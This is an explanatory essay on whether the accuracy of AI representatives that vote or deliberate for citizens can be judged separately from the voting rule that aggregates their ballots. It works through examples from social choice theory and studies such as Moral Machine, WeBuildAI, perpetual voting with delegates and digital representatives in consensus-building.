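# Aggregating the preferences of citizens represented by AI: can the quality of representation be separated from the aggregation rule?

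## How AI representatives would feed a collective decision

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision, usually using ballots that the members fill in themselves. Language models could fill in some or all of those ballots, either by predicting what each citizen would choose or by speaking for the citizen in a discussion. An AI representative, also called a "digital twin" or "digital representative", is a model that states or predicts the preferences of one particular citizen, or votes according to them. Augmented democracy is the wider idea of using such software to let citizens take part more often, and on more specific questions than a choice between parties. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces this idea to a 2018 proposal by César Hidalgo.

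The system has two parts, the AI representatives and the aggregation rule that turns everybody's ballots into a collective outcome. Ideally, one team could make the representatives accurate while another picked a good rule, and each could improve its part without consulting the other. Whether the two parts can be separated in this way depends on what "separate" means.

### From a citizen's answers to a decision

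The process has five steps: collect data from a citizen, build a representative from the data, have it produce a ballot or a statement, aggregate, and decide. Gudiño-Rosero carried out the first four with data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw random pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred in each pair. They also gave their age, sex, location and political orientation. The researchers then fine-tuned language models (continued training existing models) on part of the answers and had them predict choices they had not seen. Adding up the choices gave an estimate of what the whole group wanted. The study ended by comparing predicted and real answers, both for individuals and for the group. In a working system, a city or a parliament would then carry out the fifth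 step by acting on the result.

The third step can also produce text. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure in which three to five people in the United Kingdom each write an opinion on a political question. A language model acting as mediator drafts a consensus statement, each person critiques the draft, and the mediator revises it. An AI representative can write the opinion and the critique in a participant's place. The aggregation rule in this procedure is itself a large language model, so "rule" has to cover more than vote counting.

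There are n citizens, and Pᵢ stands for the preferences of citizen i. The true profile P = (P₁, …, Pₙ) lists the citizens' own preferences, and the predicted profile P̂ = (P̂₁, …, P̂ₙ) lists the preferences that their AI representatives report. The aggregation rule F turns a profile into an outcome, so F(P) is the outcome that the citizens' own ballots would produce, and F(P̂) is the outcome that the representatives' ballots produce. Citizen i's representation error is the difference between Pᵢ and P̂ᵢ.

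Accuracy has two meanings here. Individual accuracy is how often a representative matches its own citizen, and population accuracy is how closely the distribution of reported preferences matches that of the whole population. Population accuracy can be perfect even when individual accuracy is zero. For example, if Ana wants a park and Ben wants a pool, but Ana's representative votes for the pool and Ben's votes for the park, each option still gets one vote. Any rule that ignores who cast each ballot will therefore give the same result as if both representatives had been right.

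### Five ways to count

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* contains an example with 21 voters and four candidates that is small enough to check by hand.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A wins with 8 votes, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. B wins with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. Pairwise majority compares the candidates two at a time. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A candidate that wins all its head-to-head votes, as C does, is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who argued that such a candidate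 should be elected.

Approval voting lets each voter mark any number of candidates as acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The rankings in the table do not determine the winner. If all voters approve only their favourite, A wins. If they all approve their top two, B wins with 16 marks. If the eight voters who rank A first approve their top two and everybody else approves only a favourite, C wins with 11 marks to B's 10. An AI representative that had learned a citizen's ranking perfectly could not fill in an approval ballot without also learning which candidates the citizen considers acceptable.

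These rules pick one winner. Many public decisions have several, such as the members of a committee or the projects in a city budget, and these also raise the question of how much a minority should get. In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, Lackner and Skowron (2020) imagine 100 voters who must fill three seats. Sixty-six approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. Electing the three candidates with the most approvals, a, b and c, leaves 34 voters without anyone they approved. Electing a, b and d gives two seats to the group of 66 and one to the group of 33, which is roughly in line with their sizes. A proportional rule gives each cohesive group of voters influence in line with its size, so it tends to choose the second committee.

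The method of equal shares is a proportional rule for budgets. It first divides the money equally among the voters. A project is affordable if its supporters have enough left between them to pay for it. The rule funds the affordable project that takes the least from each supporter, splits the cost among them as equally as possible, and repeats until no remaining project is affordable. Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron proposed the rule for committees, under the name "Rule X", in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019). *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) extended it to projects of unequal cost. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) examines its later use in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents divided a public budget.

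*Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a guide on a website that promotes the rule, gives an example with 11 voters and €1,100. The options are a bike path (€700, 7 votes), an outdoor gym (€400, 6 votes), a park (€250, 5 votes), a playground (€200, 4 votes) and a children's library (€100, 3 votes). Most cities go down the list in order of votes, which here would spend the whole budget on the bike path and the gym. Everyone who wanted the gym also wanted the bike path, so four voters would get nothing. Under equal shares, each voter starts with €100. The bike path's seven supporters spend all of theirs on it. The playground then costs its four supporters €50 each, and the library costs its three supporters about €33 each. This leaves €100 unspent, which is why users of the method usually run it with a nominal budget somewhat larger than the real one.

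Peters and colleagues proved a guarantee for this rule that applies to any group of voters. If a share of the budget proportional to the group's size could buy a set of projects that every member approves, then at least one member must approve at least as many of the funded projects as that set contains. The group therefore cannot make every member better off by withdrawing its share and buying such a set itself.

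### A cycle, and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority, seemingly the most natural extension of majority rule, can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B (voters 1 and 3), B to C (voters 1 and 2) and C to A (voters 2 and 3), so no option beats both of the others and there is no Condorcet winner. If a chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order. The Borda count doesn't pick a winner here either, because it gives every option three points.

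Condorcet published the cycle in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He listed properties that one might want any rule to have, here in the form that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the rule always returns a ranking of the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
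- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how individuals order x and y.

With more than two options, no rule has all five properties.

Each familiar rule gives up something. Pairwise majority gives up social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda count gives up independence. Suppose the seven of the 21 voters who ranked the candidates B, D, C, A now rank them B, C, D, A. C gains seven points and beats B by 45 to 44. No voter has changed their ranking of B relative to C, so the winner has changed only because those seven voters moved D below C, even though nobody ranks D first.

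Arrow's theorem covers only rules based solely on rankings, because Arrow thought it made no sense to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. It does not apply to rules that take grades or intensities as input, but anyone using those rules has to say how one voter's grades compare with another's. The related Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a separate problem, voters' incentives to misreport their preferences.

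Even if every AI representative knew its citizen perfectly, so that P̂ = P, the 21 citizens would still get A under plurality, B under the Borda count and C under pairwise majority. The outcome would still depend on which rule somebody chose, and Arrow's result means that no rule is obviously the right choice.

### Three senses of "separable"

The weakest sense is separability in accounting: the total loss splits into a part due to the representatives and a part due to the rule. That is always possible. Let W(x) be the value of an outcome x to the citizens, judged by their true preferences on whatever measure one picks, and let W* be the value of the best outcome available. Then

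W* − W(F(P̂)) = [W* − W(F(P))] + [W(F(P)) − W(F(P̂))]

The first bracket is the welfare the rule loses even with perfect ballots. Theorists often study a related measure called distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare of the option a rule selects. The second bracket is the change in welfare from replacing the citizens' own ballots with their representatives' ballots. W(F(P)) cancels, so the equation holds for every rule and every pattern of errors, as long as F returns an outcome for both profiles. Arrow's framework guarantees this because it assumes people choose a rule before they know anyone's preferences, so the rule must return an outcome for any profile.

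But F appears in the second bracket as well as the first. The 11-voter budget shows the effect when one representative mistakenly reports a vote for the gym instead of the bike path its citizen wanted. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives this altered ballot as a second example, in which equal shares now funds the gym, the park and the playground. Counting by most votes still funds the gym and the bike path, but in the opposite order. One measure of value is the number of citizens' true votes that go to funded projects. By that measure, the best affordable package costs €950, includes everything except the bike path, and satisfies 18 votes.

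| Rule | Value on true ballots | Value on predicted ballots | Loss due to the rule | Loss due to the representatives | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes first | 13 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 14 | 15 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The same mistake causes no loss under one rule, but replaces two of the three funded projects under the other. The loss under the second rule is negative because the wrong ballot happened to produce a package that satisfies one more true vote. A different measure of value, such as one that penalised leaving any voter with nothing, would change the figures again. The loss due to the representatives is therefore well defined only once someone has fixed both the rule and the measure.

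Separability in design is a stronger condition. It means that one can choose the best representatives without knowing the rule, and the best rule without knowing the representatives' errors. The equation does not guarantee this. A representative that always gets its citizen's favourite right but scrambles the rest of the ranking does no harm under plurality, but could do considerable harm under the Borda count. Whether such cases are common enough to matter in a real system is partly an empirical question.

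Separability in meaning holds if one can define good representation without naming the procedure that the representative takes part in. A definition based on matching the citizen's ranking meets this condition. Jarrett and colleagues instead define good representation relative to a class of decision procedures. They compare the outcomes that the representatives would bring about with those that the citizens would have brought about themselves, and score the representatives by the largest gap in expected value under any procedure in the class. On this definition, a representative can use quite different words from its citizen and still count as good, provided the difference never affects the result. It can also be good for one class of procedures and bad for another.

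Since nobody can dispute the accounting, the disagreement is about design and meaning. There are four main positions. The first treats the two parts separately, making each representative as faithful to its citizen as possible and choosing the rule on its own merits. The second defines representation by the rule, so a good representative is one that leads the procedure to the outcome it would have reached if the citizen had taken part. The third relies on a representative sample. It holds that a collective decision needs an accurate picture of the population, which a random selection of real citizens can supply without a model of everybody. The fourth relies on deliberation, usually in a mini-public (a randomly selected group of citizens who deliberate on behalf of the population). It holds that a decision should count people's considered preferences, the ones they hold after learning the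 facts and hearing others' reasons.

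## The case for separating representation from aggregation

César Hidalgo's proposal for augmented democracy changes who casts the votes but not how they are counted. *Augmented Democracy*, his page of answers to questions about his TED talk, describes software that predicts how each user would vote on every bill before the country's parliament. Adding up the predictions gives an estimate of the support each bill would have had if the users had voted directly.

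Hidalgo proposes using AI because people have little time. Madrid let residents propose and vote on public investments worth €30 million in one round, yet only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual, which asks the public simple questions about Senate bills, had run for more than a decade and still drew only a few thousand votes per bill. He concludes that new ways to communicate won't raise participation much, and that citizens need technology that lets them attend to more decisions.

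In Hidalgo's design, a user's digital twin learns from questionnaires, the user's corrections and data such as reading and shopping habits. The user picks the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and can switch at any time, and the system can publish estimates of each algorithm's accuracy and bias. None of this depends on how parliament counts votes. Hidalgo points out that if every twin copied the vote of its user's elected representative, the system would reproduce present-day democracy. He thought the technology was not ready, although he was judging it by assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and he recommended only unofficial, non-binding trials.

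Gudiño-Rosero, who later tested the idea with language models, states that an agent must represent a citizen accurately enough before it can extend that citizen's participation. An accurate representative could, for example, support one party's housing policy and another's tax policy. In the Brazilian data, the models predicted individual choices better than a rule that assumed everyone backs every proposal from their own side's candidate.

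The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders go further in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They imagine a proxy that asks its owner questions only when it cannot confidently infer the owner's position. Ballots could then include hundreds of items, and people who rarely vote, often poorer people, could have a more equal say. Their most radical version is a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote.

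Schneier and Sanders regard a proxy that casts votes as far more speculative than one that gives advice. It could misjudge its owner's preferences, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. Engineers could work on these faults in the representative whatever the voting rule. A more basic worry is that citizens who leave political debate to a proxy may end up with fewer convictions for it to represent, because people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate.

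### Virtual democracy

Computer scientists have built small versions of such a system under the name virtual democracy. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) describes it as a proposal to automate decisions by learning a model of each person's preferences and feeding the predictions into a voting rule. An early example, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), used 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when it must harm one of two groups.

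They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims of each type and whether the victims were crossing legally. For each person i they estimated a list of weights βᵢ, one per feature. The utility of an outcome x is βᵢᵀx, the weighted sum of its features. The model allows for inconsistent answers by adding random noise to each utility before the person chooses. Because utility is calculated from features, the model can also rank outcomes the person has never seen. A car cannot run 1.3 million models in a split second, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance into one summary model, which picks the outcome with the highest utility.

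A simulation with 20 voters found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Moral Machine visitors gave about 14 answers each. On the Moral Machine data, the summary model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These agreement rates measure only what is lost by averaging the individual models. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test cases, so we can't tell from these rates how well the models represent them.

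Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that once a single model of this kind describes the whole population, the option with the highest score wins, or at least ties for first place, under plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules. The theorem covers any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up a ballot. A single model treats the differences between people as noise around one shared view, so averaging makes the rule irrelevant only by removing the disagreements that cause rules to give different results. The 21 voters in the earlier example, who elect A, B or C depending on the rule, cannot come from such a model.

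Chandak, Goel and Peters kept some of that disagreement by using one model per country and combining the models' preferences by vote. Because learning and voting were separate steps, they could apply several voting rules to the same models and compare the outcomes. They caution that their results do not show that such models are fit for automating moral reasoning.

A smaller project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), kept every individual model. It worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that matches surplus food from shops with organisations such as food pantries and finds volunteers to drive it there. The non-profit's staff made the matches by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food tends to stay there.

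Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations took part in the *WeBuildAI* study. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other features. A program learned weights for these features from the answers, and most participants also wrote a scoring rule of their own. The researchers tested both models on 50 new comparisons and let each participant choose one as their representative. For the 14 people whose results are reported, the learned models matched 83% of answers on average, with a range of 56% to 94%, and the handwritten rules matched 78%.

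Ten of the 15 people who finished the process chose the learned model. One man chose his own rule over a learned model that was better by the usual measure of individual accuracy, matching 90% of his answers where his rule matched 76%. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case judgements.

For each donation, every model ranks all the recipient organisations, a Borda count combines the rankings, and a human dispatcher chooses from the top twelve. All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers applied these weights by copying votes, without changing anybody's model. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing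 efficiency. The people who eat the food had no models, and staff of the recipient organisations stood in for them.

Lee and colleagues did not fully separate representation from aggregation, however. They chose the Borda count partly because it has theoretical guarantees when the representatives' ballots are noisy estimates of people's true preferences.

### Why expected utilities can be enough

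The best formal argument for separation applies to a rule that adds up utilities. Let uᵢ(x) be the benefit of option x to citizen i, on a scale that all citizens share, and let D be the data collected from everybody. Nobody knows uᵢ(x) exactly, but a representative can report its expected value given the data, written E[uᵢ(x) | D]. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so

E[Σᵢ uᵢ(x) | D] = Σᵢ E[uᵢ(x) | D]

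The left side is the expected total welfare from x, and the right side is the sum of the representatives' reports. A rule that picks the option with the highest sum therefore maximizes expected total welfare, and no other method could do better on average with the same data. If total utility is also the measure of value, the rule causes no loss, because adding up the true utilities always finds the best option. The loss due to the representatives is on average as small as possible given the data. One team can work on the expected utilities, and the rule simply adds them.

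Suppose there is a 60% chance that a citizen would gain 1 from A and nothing from B, and a 40% chance that they would gain 2 from B and nothing from A. The citizen would most likely vote for A, but their representative should report expected utilities of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. With 100 such citizens, A wins unanimously if the system counts each person's most likely vote, but B wins by 80 to 60 if it adds the expected utilities. If the citizens' situations were unrelated and they all voted in person, A would probably still win, by about 60 votes to 40, because votes don't record that B's supporters gain twice as much as A's.

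The equation holds even if the representatives' errors are correlated. Suppose one unknown fact determines whether all 100 citizens gain from A or all gain from B. The expected totals are still 60 and 80, so B is still the better choice on average, but it now has a 60% chance of benefiting nobody. Anyone who cares about that risk as well as the average needs to know how the errors are correlated, which the sum of the reports does not show.

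Each representative has to use everybody's data, because calibration on its own citizen's data is not enough. A representative is calibrated if, over the many cases in which it reports 0.6, the true value averages 0.6. Suppose a new bus route would benefit either all of 100 citizens by 1 each or none of them, with even odds at the start. Each citizen's data contain an independent clue that is right 60% of the time, and 55 clues favour the route while 45 count against it. Representatives that look only at their own citizen's data report expected benefits of 0.6 or 0.4, which add up to 51. The route would therefore lose to an alternative that is certain to give each citizen 0.7, for a total of 70. But someone who saw all the clues would put the chance that the route benefits everybody at about 98%, which makes its expected total about 98.

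So each representative is independent of the aggregation rule but not of the other representatives' data. This is awkward for Hidalgo, who wants each person's data to stay in a private store. He suggests federated learning, which trains a shared algorithm on data held in many places without first bringing the data together.

The argument also needs utilities that are comparable between people, and the Moral Machine system shows that a modelling assumption can set the scale for comparison without anyone noticing. The system follows the total-utility rule, because averaging everybody's weights and picking the highest score gives the same winner as adding up everybody's estimated utilities. Its model assumes the same amount of random noise in everybody's answers. People who answer more consistently therefore tend to get larger weights and count for more, although there is no reason to think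 they have more at stake. The Borda count avoids this problem because it uses only rankings, but it also ignores how strongly people feel.

The argument also requires a fixed list of options. It identifies the best option on the list, which may still be a poor one, and any option added later needs new reports. Models that predict preferences from the features of options can supply these reports if the same features describe the new option well.

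Finally, the representatives must report expected utilities, not predicted votes or the probabilities of votes. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a kidney exchange project that turned the probability that people would choose one type of patient over another into a measure of social benefit. Even if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, treating the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much. The tests in Brazil and at 412 Food Rescue scored predicted choices, so a representative could do well on them and still report the wrong utilities.

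The same reports work for any rule that adds utilities, including one that gives groups unequal weights. The proof does not extend to plurality, the Borda count or the method of equal shares. It also gives little reason to model each citizen separately. An unweighted total stays the same if Ana's and Ben's representatives swap reports, so a good estimate of each option's average utility would work just as well.

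### Standing in for absent voters

*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) combines AI representatives with rules that do more than add utilities. In perpetual voting, the same group makes a long series of decisions, and the rule tracks who has gotten their way so that minorities sometimes win. These rules assume that everybody votes in every round.

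Absences distort the records. Under a rule called Perpetual Consensus, each voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 per round. The winner's supporters also lose a total weight equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. If 10 of 20 voters approve the first winner, each of them loses 2 and ends the round at 0, while the other 10 rise to 2. The rule counts absent voters as approving nothing, so their weight only grows. Somebody who misses the first five rounds comes back with a weight of 6, even if they liked every decision.

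The researchers simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. They ran the simulation 100 times. Each option had random scores on five features. Each voter weighted the features differently and approved any option whose weighted total, plus a little noise, passed a threshold. Voters approved about two options per round. An artificial delegate learned an absent voter's weights and threshold from that voter's past approvals and filled in the missing ballot.

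The study measured fairness in three ways. The longest dry spell is the longest run of rounds in which a voter approves none of the winners. The Gini influence coefficient runs from 0, when all voters have equal influence, to 1, when influence is as unequal as possible. Quota compliance is how often voters have had about as many wins as the support for their views entitles them to.

| Rule | How it chooses | Effect of absences | Quota compliance with delegates, against full turnout |
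|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Most approvals in the current round | Can help the minority when many majority voters are away | Similar |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Each win adds a load of 1, which supporters share; the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest load wins | Longer dry spells, but more equal influence | Similar |
| Perpetual Consensus | Supporters with the largest combined weight | Longer dry spells and less equal influence | Slightly lower |
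| Perpetual Quota | Supporters who are furthest behind their quotas | Longer dry spells and less equal influence | Slightly lower |

When delegates voted on behalf of absent voters, dry spells and inequality of influence typically did not differ significantly from those under full turnout. The results stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds, which left the delegates with too few past votes to learn from.

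This is some evidence for separability in design, because the delegates learned without information about the rule and the same method worked reasonably well under all four rules. The small drop in quota compliance under two of them suggests that the rule still made some difference. The simulation was also an easy test, because the invented voters decided by nearly the same formula that the delegates fitted, their preferences never changed, and they did not talk to one another. Real citizens might differ on all these points.

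Shah and colleagues also checked whether the delegates changed the decisions, but their measure is generous. It counts a round as a match if the result agrees with either the full-turnout result or the result without the absent voters, even though delegates are meant to correct the latter. The delegates estimate utilities, as the expected-utility argument requires, but then reduce them to approvals. The researchers leave using the utilities directly to future work.

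### Auditing and replacing the parts

Separation has practical advantages even where the formal argument does not apply. An auditor can test a representative by comparing its answers to new questions with its citizen's, as the researchers did at 412 Food Rescue, without knowing the aggregation rule. Citizens can run the same test themselves. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a proxy should predict its owner's answer to a new question and then check with the owner, who learns how far to trust it and can decide how often it should ask. If the quality of a representative depended on the rule, every change of rule would require another audit.

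Separate parts are also easier to replace. Hidalgo's marketplace works only if competing algorithms can fill in the same ballot. A city could change its aggregation rule without collecting everybody's data again, unless the new rule needs information that the old ballots lack, as approval voting might.

The third practical reason is that different people should probably make the two choices. Companies may well build the representatives, but the public should choose the voting rule because it determines how much power each group has. Citizens could choose the rule before anyone knows what the representatives will report, which would make it harder to pick one for its result. At 412 Food Rescue, participants set the weights of the different groups, but the researchers had already proposed the rule, the Borda count. The researchers explained it to participants and avoided the words "democratic"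 and "equal" so as not to sway them.

Schneier and Sanders expect AI proxies to appear first outside government, and mention proposals for the proxies to vote on behalf of investment funds that control corporate shares. At 412 Food Rescue, the models only made recommendations, and the dispatcher could choose any of the twelve organisations on the list.

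## The case that a good representative depends on the rule

Suppose 100 citizens look identical in the data, but 60 prefer party A and 40 prefer party B. Each has an AI representative with one vote. If every representative casts its citizen's most likely vote, all 100 vote for A, and individual accuracy is 60%. If each representative instead votes at random, choosing A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, individual accuracy falls to 52% on average, because a representative matches its citizen when both choose A (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both choose B (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

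Under majority rule, casting the most likely vote works better. A wins, as it would have if the citizens had voted themselves. Random votes would give A a majority about 97% of the time, but only slightly more than half the time if the citizens had split 51 to 49.

Under a proportional rule, the ranking reverses, and random votes represent the citizens better than the most likely votes do. If ten council seats are divided in proportion to the votes, the citizens' own ballots would give A six seats and B four. The most likely votes give A all ten, leaving B's 40 supporters without a seat, whereas random votes usually give B about four.

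A better model can't settle the matter, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes one citizen from another. In this case, the team can't design the representatives separately from the aggregation rule, because it has to know what the votes are for.

### Judging representatives by their effect on the outcome

One response is to include the decision procedure in the definition of a good representative. Jarrett and colleagues argue that the alternative, requiring a digital clone that behaves exactly as its citizen would in every situation, is both too strong and too weak a test.

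Requiring each of a representative's responses to match what its citizen would have said is too strong a test, because two critiques that raise the same objection in different styles could lead a mediator to make the same revision. The test is also too weak, because a real model never matches its citizen perfectly and small differences can compound. Each response changes the draft that everybody sees next, so a representative could score well at every step while the process moves further and further from the result the citizens would have reached themselves.

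Their own measure compares final outcomes. Let π* be the citizens' behaviour, π̃ the behaviour of the group once representatives have replaced some or all of them, and τ a decision procedure, or "mechanism". Let Q(ω) be the payoffs from outcome ω. Then

Representativity(π*, π̃) = max over τ in T and Q in 𝒬 of L(E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ])

L measures the gap between the two expected payoffs, T is the class of mechanisms considered, and 𝒬 is the class of payoff functions. Despite the name, a lower score is better. A score of zero means that replacing the citizens would not change the expected payoffs under any mechanism in T.

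Jarrett and colleagues also compare three tests for representatives. Cloning requires identical behaviour in every situation. A one-step test requires that the representatives never change the expected value of the next step. The payoff test requires only the same expected payoffs at the end. They prove that a representative that passes one test also passes the ones after it.

If T contains every possible mechanism and 𝒬 contains every possible value function, the one-step test is identical to cloning. The proposition does not establish the same for the payoff test. It proves that the payoff test is strictly easier to pass only when payoffs ignore some part of people's behaviour, such as their writing style.

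Unless some aggregation rules are excluded, however, the payoff test seems to require a representative to be a clone of the citizen it represents. A mechanism could consist of a single question, with the exact wording of the answer deciding the outcome. If payoffs can depend on the outcome in any way, then any difference between how the representative and the citizen tend to word their answers will change somebody's expected payoff.

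The experiment used the procedure in which a language model drafts and revises a consensus statement. The data covered 1,662 episodes with 2,290 participants. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write a participant's critique of the draft. They gave each model the participant's opinion on the question, along with the participant's opinions and critiques on other questions. They tested the models on people and questions that were not in the training data. Models given only a person's demographics predicted the critiques much less well.

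One participant accepted a tax on wealth but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model's response included the same concern, while the smaller model's response only expressed agreement with the draft.

The researchers replaced either one participant's critique or everyone's with model-written ones, then let the mediator revise the statement. Another model estimated how much each participant would agree with the revised statement. Critiques from models without fine-tuning significantly reduced the estimated agreement, while critiques from fine-tuned models reduced it little or not at all.

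A separate language model also compared the new statements with those based on the real critiques. The weakest model fell 13% short of the best possible score when it replaced one person and 30% short when it replaced everyone. The researchers attributed the smaller gap to the mediator, which tends to disregard outlying critiques. So a poor representative did limited damage partly because of the rule. If each participant had a veto, the same representative could have blocked the statement.

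These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers relied on a payoff model instead of asking participants whether they accepted the new statements. The representatives wrote only the critiques, and they could read an opinion the citizen had already written on the same question. Training rewarded imitating the citizen's text rather than producing similar outcomes. The study also used only one mediator, so it did not measure the largest gap across a class of mechanisms. Jarrett and colleagues intend such representatives for simulations that help improve decision procedures, and do not propose replacing people with them in real decisions.

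### Different rules use different information

The economist Amartya Sen used the term "informational basis" for the facts about people that a method of social judgement takes into account. *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (Nunley, 2026) similarly describes voting rules by the information they use. All of them could start from the same table of utilities, but plurality uses only each voter's favourite, the Borda count uses each voter's ranking but ignores the strength of their preferences, and score voting adds up the utilities themselves.

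The aggregation rule affects which of a representative's mistakes matter. Suppose a citizen values a library at 10, a park at 9 and a car park at 0, and approves of anything worth at least 5. One representative slightly misjudges the library and the park, and so ranks them in the wrong order. Another ranks all three options correctly but badly underestimates the park.

| | Citizen | First representative | Second representative |
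|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for library, park, car park | 10, 9, 0 | 9, 10, 0 | 10, 2, 0 |
| Plurality vote | Library | Park | Library |
| Borda points | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Approvals | Library and park | Library and park | Library only |

The first representative is perfect for approval voting and much closer to the citizen's scores, while the second is perfect for plurality and the Borda count. An auditor would need to know how the city counts votes before recommending one of them.

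A representative that knows its citizen's utilities exactly must turn them into a ballot, and the best way to do so depends on the rule. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, study instructions for doing this. Suppose 60 citizens value A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, and 40 value A at 0 and B at 1, so the total value is 36 for A and 64 for B. Under plurality, A wins by 60 to 40 if each representative votes for its citizen's favourite. If each instead votes at random in proportion to its citizen's utilities, the expected vote for each option equals its total utility, and B is almost certain to win.

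Caragiannis and Procaccia prove that this kind of random voting gets close to the best possible welfare under plurality when voters greatly outnumber the options. Under the same rule, any fixed instruction, such as "vote for the favourite", can lose a factor of order m² with m options. The corresponding factor under approval voting is only of order m. When each voter votes against one option and the option with the fewest votes against it wins, the possible loss from a fixed instruction is unbounded.

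They were thinking of machines that work together, such as rovers on Mars, and citizens might be less happy with random votes. In the example, the representatives of the first 60 citizens vote for their citizens' less preferred option 40% of the time. A citizen who checked those votes could reasonably conclude that the representative was faulty, even though voting this way gives the group a better result.

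### What rankings leave out

Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose because its ballots leave out information. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the option the rule selects, so a distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option. In the standard setting, each citizen's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, and an option's welfare is the sum of all citizens' utilities for it. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) cites the established result that the lowest achievable distortion is of order m², where m is the number of options, for rules that use only rankings and involve no chance.

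Plurality achieves this. With 100 citizens and ten options, the winner must get at least ten votes. Each citizen who voted for the winner values it at 0.1 or more, since it is their favourite and their ten utilities add up to 1. The winner's total utility is therefore at least 1. No option's total can exceed 100, so the ratio of the best option's total to the winner's is at most 100.

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) shows that rules that use chance can do better, with a distortion of order √m. These are worst-case bounds, and the distortion in real votes may be much lower. But the bounds apply even if every AI representative reports its citizen's ranking perfectly.

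AI might help by predicting how strongly citizens hold their preferences, which rankings leave out. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues consider rules that receive citizens' true rankings plus a prediction that could be wrong. They define a rule's consistency as its distortion when the prediction is right, and its robustness as its worst distortion under any prediction. They prove that if the prediction only names the best option, no deterministic rule can have both consistency better than order m² and finite robustness.

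A small example shows how the proof works. Ninety citizens form nine groups of ten, and each group has a different favourite. Everybody ranks a tenth option, O, second, and the AI predicts that O is best. If the rule elects O, the citizens may all value only their favourites, which makes O worth nothing and the distortion infinite. If the rule elects one group's favourite, that group's members may value all ten options equally, at 0.1 each, while everybody else values their top two at 0.5 each. The winner is then worth 1 in total, and O is worth 41. The rankings and the prediction are the same in both cases, so the rule's choice can't depend on which one holds.

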